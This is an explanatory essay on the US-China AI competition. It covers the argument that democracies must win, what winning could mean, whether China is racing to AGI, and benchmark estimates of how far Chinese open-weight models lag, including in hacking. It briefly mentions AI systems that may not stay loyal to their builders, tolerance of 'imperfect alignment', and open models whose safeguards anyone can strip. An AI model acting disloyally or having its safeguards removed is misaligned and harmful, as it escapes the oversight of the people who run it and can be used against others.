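# Winning the AI competition with China: technological leadership, control of infrastructure and the role of private industry

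## The argument that democracies must win in AI

Many officials, company executives and researchers, most of them American, believe that democracies are competing with authoritarian states over artificial intelligence (AI) and must win. Keegan McBride, who writes on technology policy, made this case in *Regulation is Not Enough*, an article published on 29 June 2023 in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy. Public debate at the time was mostly about how to regulate AI. McBride thought regulation was important but insufficient, and wrote that democracies "must now focus on winning the race for AI supremacy". He argued that winning would require technological dominance, ownership of the infrastructure that AI runs on, and the integration of private industry into national strategy.

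The article is short, and McBride leaves some of his steps implicit. Spelled out, the reasoning has five:

1. AI gives great power to the states that lead in it. McBride expects power to shift, worldwide, towards those who can build and use AI.
2. Leadership depends on the best systems, on infrastructure and on industry. Private companies do most of the inventing and own most of the infrastructure, so a state cannot lead without them.
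3. Authoritarian rivals are gaining, and they are less restrained. They can gather personal and biometric data, and deploy AI, in ways that a democracy never could.
4. Regulation alone will not keep the lead. While democracies write rules for themselves, Russia and China are building an authoritarian alternative and exporting it.
5. So winning must come first.

The last item is the conclusion, but people often assert it by itself and use it as a premise in arguments for policies such as more public spending or lighter regulation.

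### Models, chips and the companies that make them

The AI systems at issue are mostly large language models and related systems, which produce text, computer code, images or speech. Such a model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. To train it, the developer has the model predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text and other data, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the errors, for weeks or months. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means using the finished weights to answer a question or carry out a task. Each answer costs little, but serving hundreds of millions of users is expensive.

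Both jobs consist largely of multiplying numbers, and specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), do many of these multiplications at once. Data centres house thousands of these chips, along with the power supply and cooling they need. This processing power is called compute. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, described compute in a policy paper of May 2026 as "the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI models". A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time.

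Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify an open-weight model. This matters in a contest between states because a company or its government can cut off access to a closed model but cannot recall weights that people have already copied.

The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with Meta and others behind them. The main Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Chinese developers have been especially strong in open-weight models. Caleb Withers, commenting in CNAS's annotated *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), judged that these already beat American open-weight models in both capability and use. (CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is a Washington think tank.)

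The American company Nvidia designs the chips that most developers want, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan with machines from ASML in the Netherlands. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* cites these three companies to explain why democracies lead in hardware. Huawei is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia.

### Who the two sides are

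McBride uses "democratic", "western" and "the West" more or less interchangeably. This is common in the literature but a little misleading, because Taiwan is indispensable to the hardware lead and is western only in a political sense. McBride also describes the equipment behind Taiwan's chipmaking as American. That is partly true, but the ASML machines are Dutch, so the United States needs at least two other governments to cooperate if it is to control who gets advanced chips.

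The members of this camp also want somewhat different things. McBride himself mentions the European Union's pursuit of "digital sovereignty", or more control over its own data and digital supply chains, and its troubled attempt to set up a European data infrastructure, GAIA-X, outside the influence of large companies. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw a tension between American officials' public talk of "dominance" and their wish for allies to build on American technology. He noted that foreign governments already worried about depending on American cloud providers and feared that Washington would use that dependence as leverage.

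On the other side, McBride names Russia and China together as the states whose conduct undermines democratic rules, but every later example in the article is Chinese: undersea cables, data centres built abroad under the "digital Silk Road" programme, chip manufacturing and a hardware purchase by ByteDance. Two years earlier, the *Final Report* of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) had divided the roles in a similar way. It named Russia, along with China and others, for cyberattacks and disinformation, but only China as a country able to overtake the United States. In this argument, Russia is a state that uses digital tools against democracies, but not a competitor in building the best models.

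That leaves the United States and China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called China "second only to the United States in AI capabilities" and the country most likely to surpass it, in an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, Dan Wang estimated that American models were six to nine months ahead of China's and that the United States had about seven times as much compute. Estimates like these include no third country. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, objects that everyone else has little say in how the two build, test and govern the technology. McBride similarly expected that countries unable to afford an AI industry of their own would become "new battlegrounds", where foreign companies fight for market share.

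### How the idea developed, 2017 to 2025

American fear of losing to China in AI dates from 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the idea. On 20 July of that year China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). The council aimed to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It wanted a "first-mover advantage", but conceded that China still lacked major original results in core algorithms, high-end chips and much else. It said it was acting urgently because developed countries were already treating AI as a major strategy for competitiveness and national security. The first premise therefore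 has adherents in Beijing too, and officials in each country can cite the other's plans as proof of it.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence voted unanimously to approve its final report and delivered it to Congress and the president on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they told Americans that their country was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era", and that the competition with China was also about values because China used AI for surveillance and repression. The commissioners thought China could take the lead within a decade. They asked for $32 billion a year in non-defence AI research by 2026,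 a chip industry at least two generations ahead of China's, and a closer partnership between government and companies. These requests included all three of the conditions that McBride listed two years later.

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives weapons, military decision-making and human rights abuses as the official reasons. However, one official it quotes also pointed to the 2017 plan's goal of China leading in AI by 2030.

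In July 2025, the race became the official premise of American AI policy. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Its three pillars are faster innovation, more infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Under the third, the administration wants allies to adopt American hardware, models and standards, and wants to stop adversaries from "free-riding" on American investment. President Trump's advisers also compared the contest to the space race, which the United States had won. The 2021 commission had rejected that comparison on the grounds that AI, unlike the race to the moon or any single breakthrough, would spread into every field.

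### Where people disagree with the premises

Hardly anyone denies that AI matters to national power. The dispute over premise 1 is about how much power a lead confers, and how. Hal Brands, a historian of American strategy, offers one mechanism: Brands (2025), in *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China*, holds that the country setting the pace in an era's key technologies tends to set that era's rules. The White House makes a similar claim about technical standards, which it expects the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set. These are generalisations about a tendency, and they don't say how large a lead has to be. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, presses on that gap. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a marginal advantage on a frontier model turns into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, alliances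 and engineering talent should stop counting once one side has the better model. I<br>

f only a large and lasting lead brings dominance, premise 1 gives much weaker support to premise 5.

The conditions in premise 2 vary by author. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, named innovation, infrastructure and global partnerships in a statement reproduced in Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*. His list includes allies where McBride's has private industry, which the Action Plan treats as the engine of innovation. McBride acknowledges a drawback of his own version, which is that a state that relies on companies for its AI becomes dependent on them. Amodei has raised this concern about his own industry, ranking AI companies just after authoritarian governments in his account of who might misuse the technology.

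Premise 3 combines two claims, and McBride's evidence for the first is mixed. He cites ByteDance's purchase of $1 billion worth of hardware after the 2022 controls as a sign of what private companies can bring to the contest. The purchase shows that ByteDance has money to spend, but also that it needs hardware from outside suppliers. On the second claim, about restraint, the State Council's 2017 plan called for initial AI laws, ethical norms and safety assessments by 2025, so China's leaders did not intend to leave AI unregulated. They may well regulate for different ends, such as political control, and China could keep its advantage in gathering personal data despite such laws. China also may not be pursuing the same goal. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as pursuing other kinds of progress, under pressure from industry constraints and government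 policy.

Premise 4 has become stronger over time. In 2023 McBride called new regulatory regimes important but not sufficient, although he suspected that concerns about privacy and harm put western companies at a disadvantage. The Action Plan goes much further and treats "onerous regulation" as an obstacle to victory. One can accept the mild claim and reject the strong one, as Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's chief technology adviser, roughly did two weeks after McBride's article appeared. In Fortune's *The White House's top A.I. official says regulation won't give China advantages* (2023), she likened regulation to the brakes on a car.

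Premise 5 doesn't follow from the first four premises unless the contest can be won and the prize is worth what it would take to pursue it. Arbel and Tokson (2026) reject both assumptions in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, arguing that the competition with China is neither a race nor worth pursuing. Supporters disagree about what winning would involve. In 2023, McBride wanted democracies to "limit and control access" to the most advanced AI. By September 2024, he and Matthew Mittelsteadt had written *Competition, Not Control, is Key to Winning the Global AI Race*. In an article with Kayla Blomquist, summarised on Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page, he advised the United States to concentrate on quality, reach and adaptability.

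American policy is divided in the same way. Amodei wants tighter export controls so that China cannot build powerful AI first. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to develop its own, and he defines victory as a world that uses American technology. People can accept all five premises and still disagree about whether to sell chips to China.

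## What counts as a race and what counts as winning

People disagree about chip sales because they disagree about what winning would mean, which depends on what kind of contest AI is. Contests between states differ in whether there is a finish line, whether one side loses whatever the other gains, and whether both sides want the same prize.

A race in the strict sense is a contest with an end, in which the rivals want the same thing and only one can come first. An arms race is a build-up in which each rival feels safe only while it is at least as strong as the other. The rivals want the same thing and can't both be ahead, but nothing ends the build-up, and it may leave both poorer and in more danger. Open-ended competition is normal between industrial economies. Both sides can do well out of it, and they may not even want the same thing.

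### The Moon, the bomb and electricity

The contest to land on the Moon was a race because it had a clear end, which Arbel and Tokson call a "flag-on-the-Moon moment", only one country could be first, and the Soviet Union wanted to be, although it denied this for years. But the prize for winning a race can be modest. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) says that victories in the space race and the nuclear arms race "haven't lasted long or meant much".

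Nuclear weapons are harder to classify, because the contest changed while the technology stayed much the same. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen points out that the Second World War would surely have gone differently if the Soviet Union, Japan or Nazi Germany had built the bomb first, so the wartime race had a finish line. It is less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made as much difference in the Cold War, which was an arms race. For Roggeveen, whether AI development is a race therefore depends on whether AI will be a weapon that eclipses nuclear ones and whether the United States and China are already in a struggle for survival.

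No country won a race to electrify. Companies fought over market share, but countries that electrified late still got the benefits, and they traded equipment with the countries that had gone first. China's main economic planning body, the National Development and Reform Commission, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet in the state newspaper People's Daily, Transformer reports.

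The AI competition partly fits all three features of a race: a finish line, a common prize, and gains for one side that are losses for the other. A hospital that uses AI to read scans takes nothing from hospitals abroad, whereas a military advantage is by definition an advantage over someone else. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* traces the zero-sum view to Western ideas of winner-takes-all capitalism, but those can't be the whole explanation, since China's State Council was writing about "first-mover advantage" in 2017. The disputes about the finish line and the common prize are harder to settle.

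### Whether AI has a finish line

Arbel and Tokson argued in May 2026 that competition in military AI has no finish line, because capabilities keep accumulating and neither side is ever done. A country could win for good, they say, only by using its advantage to disable its rival permanently. It would have to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research and keep watch from then on, or threaten it with annihilation until it submitted. They think officials who have this in mind should say so in public.

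Arbel and Tokson add that speed can help the other side. OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. The company kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. In commerce, Arbel and Tokson see few network effects, which are advantages a product gains from having more users. Customers switch between models based on cost and convenience, so being first doesn't guarantee that a company will keep them.

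The paper's conclusion is milder than its title. It concedes that an American lead in AI is worth having but denies that this differs in kind from a lead in any other competitive industry. It therefore argues that officials should weigh the lead's benefits against its costs, as they do with prescription drugs or cars.

Many people who want the United States to win could accept most of this. A naval rivalry has no finish line either, but it still matters a great deal who has the stronger fleet on the day of a battle. In a clip that opens Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent talks about keeping a lead, which makes sense as an aim without an end point. In the next clip, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum talks about an "AI arms race" that the country cannot lose. The consultancy American Global Strategies (2026), which firmly favours winning,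 calls the AI race "a marathon, not a sprint". A marathon does have a finish line, but the firm asks for a sustained national commitment, which would also suit a contest without one.

This reply restores the case for staying ahead, but it weakens the claim that winning must come before other goals. A country that has to renew its lead every year never reaches a point when it has won and can turn to what it put off.

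Others hold that the race has a finish line, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people, or superintelligence, which would be far beyond that. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that the first country to get AGI would have a near-permanent monopoly, so countries would rush to get it first rather than settle into the kind of stalemate that nuclear weapons produced. That conclusion follows if a first mover's lead could become permanent, but whether it could is a large question in itself.

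In *The Great AI Game*, an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, Späth (2026) calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, because superior models, compute and talent help decide which of them dominates. He thinks every other country can get good-enough AI without building frontier models. His claim about the United States and China is hard to reconcile with his own finding that open models keep catching up with the frontier within months, since whichever country led would then have to keep advancing to stay ahead.

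People can behave as if they were in a race when their incentives are not those of a race. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, draws this distinction in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), where she imagines chess champions playing fiercely in a place where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but they aren't in a chess tournament, and their strategy is a mistake. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled AI races", one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, which is a fair account of how they behave. But Grace argues that this behaviour can't justify going fast when doing so greatly harms other people. For that, speed has to be the best move even for a selfish player, and she doubts that it is when nobody knows whether the systems will be loyal to whoever builds them.

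### Five meanings of winning

President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to September 2026 press coverage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). He did not specify what the winner would win. According to the Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what that is. People give at least five answers, which lead to different policies.

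| Winning means | Policies that follow | Does the contest end? | Can both sides win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching superintelligence first | Put compute and talent into one push; keep chips from rivals | Only if the first to arrive can stay ahead for good | Not if it ends |
| Having the largest share of world markets | Sell chips, cloud services and models as widely as possible | No | No |
| Having the most productive economy | Help firms adopt AI; retrain workers | No | Yes |
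| Having the best-equipped military | Speed up procurement; get new models to the armed forces early | Only through war or surrender | No, though both can lose |
| Setting the standards | Build the largest ecosystem; bring allies into it | One standard at a time | Partly, since both can use a shared standard |

The most drastic proposal is to reach superintelligence first. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both tie the prospects of a more democratic world to democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asks what the United States would do if it reached AGI a year or two before China,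 while China was catching up. An answer needs either a plan for using the lead or a reason to think China won't close it.

David Sacks says the United States is winning if 80 percent of the world uses the American technology stack and losing if 80 percent uses China's. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) proposes an export policy along these lines, recommending that the United States concentrate on cloud services and models because local companies and governments can build on both. It also warns that if Chinese models dominated, their censorship could shape public attitudes worldwide, including through schools.

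For a third group, winning means putting AI to use at home. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) tell middle powers that the race they can hope to lead is the one to adapt frontier AI to their own governments and economies. Dan Wang, quoted by Roggeveen, would drop the idea of a race and speak instead of winning "the AI future". For the United States, that would mean generating more power, reviving manufacturing and working out how to get companies and workers to use the technology.

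The military version of the race puts the most weight on speed. According to Transformer, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that the country quickest to integrate new technology into war-fighting wins. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said much the same when he ordered the use of AI in a range of military systems. He added that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend.

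Bessent has written that the real threat to AI safety is letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. Winning in this sense depends partly on persuading other governments and companies to adopt the standard.

Most officials hold several of these views at once, until a decision brings them into conflict. In May 2025 Sacks cited the need "to win the AI race" as a reason to export advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to Stanford's summary of Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. By his 80 percent test, those sales are progress. Someone who wants to reach superintelligence first and thinks compute is the scarce ingredient would see them as sending part of the lead abroad. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* traces this disagreement to assumptions that people rarely state. Those who put the frontier first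 assume that breakthroughs build on one another and are hard to copy, while those who want to spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite. If breakthroughs turn out to be easy to copy, a Manhattan Project for AI is a poor investment.

### Kahl and Mitre's five races

In 2025, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation tried to combine the different aims into one strategy. They count at least five separate races with China in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, and say that a narrow American lead in one could hide weakness in the others.

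- **Innovation.** This is the race to AGI. American companies were ahead, but Chinese models were only months behind. Kahl and Mitre recommend more compute, energy and talent, strict export controls and better protection against espionage.
- **National security.** American agencies lacked early access to the newest models and bought technology slowly, while the Chinese state requires civilian and military development to mix. The remedy is for the government and AI companies to develop applications together.
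- **The economy.** China installs more industrial robots than any other country and has factories that run around the clock without workers. Kahl and Mitre want tax credits and grants for AI in manufacturing, and a great deal of retraining.
- **The global technology stack.** American investors prefer wealthy partner countries, which leaves much of Africa, Asia and Latin America to cheaper Chinese systems that are "good enough". Government-backed finance could help American companies to compete there.
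- **The race to the bottom.** This is the one to avoid, in which both sides cut corners on safety. The authors propose crisis exercises and some narrow cooperation with Beijing, such as sharing information about AI incidents.

Few of these are races in the strict sense. A more productive Chinese economy doesn't make American factories less productive, though it may well take customers from them, and a race to the bottom has no winner. The list shows how little a lead in one race guarantees in the others, and how much the aims compete for money, chips and official attention. Kahl and Mitre don't rank them.

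By January 2026 Kahl had gone further, calling the idea of a single finish line and victor misleading in Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*. He predicted an "asymmetric" split in which American companies would stay ahead in the most advanced AI services, while Chinese companies would spread slightly weaker but cheaper models around the world and build AI into machines and factories. If he is right, each government could claim to have won.

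### Whether China wants the same prize

When people ask whether China is racing to AGI, Qian asks in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* what they mean by AGI and who they mean by China. The answers differ for the state and for the companies.

China's official AI documents focus mostly on goals other than AGI. In 2026, Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, which focuses on getting AI used across industries. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does include a goal to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The wording is cautious, and the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so the planners may not mean what Altman means by AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what the technology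 can do for its economic, political and social goals in the next five years.

The Chinese state has also made no concerted move to centralise compute, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would need. According to Kyle Chan of Brookings, Chinese developers pursue other kinds of progress, in efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines, while American companies put hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres. In a 2025 article for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods were probably inadequate for reaching it. A Chinese expert cited in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* also said that AGI was not driving Party policy or investment.

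*Beyond the AI race*, from Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at one of Beijing's leading universities, presents China as wanting to broaden access to AI and not just to be supreme in it. A Chinese institute would probably say this whatever the government's plans were.

The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI have all said they are pursuing AGI. In January 2026 Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a summit called AGI-Next, whose speakers included leading figures from Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Tencent, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. In July, according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, told employees in a memo that "anything short of the summit is failure" and that the company would put AGI research ahead of short-term commercial returns.

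TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) lists the founder's four technical priorities: long tasks, autonomous agents, "fully self-training" and "extreme safety governance". Self-training matters here because many Americans who believe the race has a finish line expect self-improving AI to be the way across it. The tone had also changed from less than a year earlier, when Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, told Reuters that superintelligence was too vague a concept to date precisely and that by 2030 AI would probably surpass people only in some respects (*Partial superintelligence by 2030?*, 2025).

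Zhipu had much less money than OpenAI to pursue AGI. By Transformer's count, it had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* takes Chinese interest in self-improvement seriously, but reports that by current assessments China is not close to starting the process. There is also disagreement about what counts as AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, both think that true AGI must have a body and act in the physical world.

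Still, China's ambitions look fairly similar to those of the United States when companies are compared with companies and governments with governments, although the resources behind them do not. In the United States, too, companies are the ones pursuing AGI, while the White House under Trump has talked more about market share and adoption. Sriram Krishnan, one of its AI advisers, dismissed imminent AGI as "a distraction". Rendall and colleagues add that a government intent on racing would be unlikely to keep loosening its own chip controls.

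### "The Most Dangerous Fiction" and its critics

*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), by the Cambridge researcher Ó hÉigeartaigh, makes the best-known argument against the idea of an AI race. He had been writing about race rhetoric since *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2017), a paper with Stephen Cave. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. In the strong version of the story, China is racing for superintelligence in order to dominate the world. He concludes that this version "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" and doesn't match the way China describes its own AI development. The story helps American companies that want public money or lighter regulation, and he fears that it could bring about the race it describes.

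Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper also contains a less famous argument, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length. Some people in each country will push for superintelligence, while to others this will sound like fantasy until quite late. This second group may still back many of the same policies, to stay ahead in what they see as an important but ordinary technology. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks this mixture is unstable, and asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if the decision-makers had held vastly different ideas of what the bombs could do.

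He contributed to the research behind his paper, the Wire China article and Transformer's history, so they should not be counted as three independent findings. But the China specialists Transformer quotes, including Sheehan and Chan, work elsewhere and reach similar views. Rendall and colleagues still said in October 2026 that China was not obviously talking or behaving as if it meant to reach superintelligence first.

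They qualified this with "at any rate in public", which is one weak point in the argument, because a country can race while denying it, as the Soviet Union did with its Moon programme. Rendall and colleagues reply that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are missing so far, though there are hints of them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* mentions reports that Chinese AI leaders had been warned not to travel to the United States, in case they were pressured there to reveal confidential information. It also mentions a government investment of 1 trillion yuan in AI and robotics, although that would serve industrial policy just as well.

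A stronger objection is that China's behaviour may reflect its constraints more than its goals. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that spreading AI through the economy suits China's strong industrial base, plentiful data from particular sectors and large pool of mid-level talent. Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so they would be unwise to rely entirely on scale. These constraints would explain the lack of an AGI programme even if the leadership badly wanted one. Beijing's response to cheaper or more plentiful chips would therefore be better evidence of its intentions than its plans are.

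A country can also end up near the frontier without aiming for it. Dan Wang, who doubts that superintelligence would give anyone a decisive advantage, expects Chinese labs to follow closely if American ones reach it. American officials would then face a capable rival, whatever the Chinese government had intended.

The argument doesn't affect most of the other meanings of winning. China's government backs open models that developers abroad build on, and in 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced a governance plan that included the development of global technical standards. The two governments want the same things on market share and standards, and a gain for one is often a loss for the other, though neither contest has an end point. On the public evidence so far, "fiction" is a fair word for the claim that the Chinese state is racing to build superintelligence. The word was already a little strong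 for the same claim about China's leading companies in 2025, and it has not fit Zhipu since Tang's memo.

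## How large technical leads are and how long they last

People who argue for winning the AI competition assume that the United States has a lead worth defending. Researchers usually measure that lead in months. They take the follower's best model and find when the leader first had one that scored as high on the same tests. If a Chinese model released in June matches an American one from February, the lead is four months.

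### Counting back from Kimi K3.1 Pro

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far the best open-weight models lag behind the frontier. It uses the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, which puts models from different years on one scale. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Claude Fable 5.2 had meanwhile raised the frontier to 368.

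The lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, and then it drops. An estimate made just after a big Chinese release will therefore look small. The estimate also depends on the starting date. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and counting from that day gives a lag of 52 days.

This kind of figure measures how long ago the leader could do what the follower can do now, not how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current ability. On 3 December, nobody knew when an open model would score 368. The same lag in months can also represent different gaps in ability. The research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January, and that the difference in scores was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.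 If progress speeds up, a four-month lag will mean a larger difference in ability.

These comparisons also leave out models that the public can't use. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic, for example, kept its Mythos Preview model from general release in the spring of 2026 because of what it could do. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, so the true lead could be longer or shorter than the public one.

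Raschka compares open models with closed ones. This is only roughly a comparison of China with the United States, because although the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, it would leave out a Chinese company's best model if the company kept it closed.

### Estimates from two to eight months

Government testers tend to find a longer lag. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. Its statisticians treat models as students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

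p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, and converts the abilities to a more readable scale. V4 Pro scored 800 on that scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. The American model closest to V4 Pro in ability was GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

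CAISI repeated the exercise in July for GLM-5.2, from Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as comparable to GPT-5.2 from December 2025 in general ability, and to Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 in hacking.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the lag only in hacking. It tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated computer networks, one of which takes 32 steps to break into fully. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a separate estimate for cybersecurity, based on Epoch's own index.

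| Tester and date | Model or models | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | General | 4 months |
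| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |

The rows cover different models, but that explains only part of the spread, because estimates for a single model vary nearly as much. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which tracks open models on another of Artificial Analysis's indexes, puts it 2.2 months behind. AISI found that V4 Pro lagged by five months on short hacking tasks, but that on the 32-step network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model in hacking.

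Most of this is due to the choice of tests. Developers decide which results to publish, whereas CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public. On one public set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting a software tool in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78 percent. *How far behind are open models?* reports the same pattern across 17 tests, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

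One likely reason is that public test questions and answers end up in training data. That can't be the only reason, since V4 Pro also did badly on a public set of hacking challenges, scoring 32 percent to GPT-5.5's 71. Easy tests also hide differences, because when every good model scores above 90 percent in mathematics, it is hard to tell who is ahead.

A model can also be close to the frontier in general but far behind in one skill. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the frontier when its weights came out in the summer of 2026. But *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2 percent in a joint American and British test of hacking ability that July, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that K3 achieved the most serious result, running code of its own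 choosing on the target, in none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models achieved it in an average of 20.

The hacking figures have alarmed members of Congress. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China wrote that nobody could still assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Their main example is a Zhipu model that an American developer judged comparable to Mythos Preview, which was five months older. That gap is only slightly shorter than six months, and Epoch AI's figure for GLM-5.3 is six to seven. The bigger change is that a model five months behind the frontier can now do more, and anyone can download it and remove its safeguards.

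These lags don't account for price. A long run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. V4 Pro got less far, but some buyers may accept that because they could run it about seventy times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run.

### The gap since early 2025

Proponents of winning the AI competition argue that authoritarian rivals are gaining, which was clearly true at the start of 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, 9.8 months behind the frontier. Raschka, using a different index, puts DeepSeek R1, released the following month, only 130 days behind.

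Estimates differ on what has happened since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the lag shrinking to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag was three months in October 2025 and four months in early 2026.

The evidence that open models have narrowed the gap is stronger for hacking. AISI staff measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, but four to seven months in July 2026. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Kimi with a model from June and concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July.

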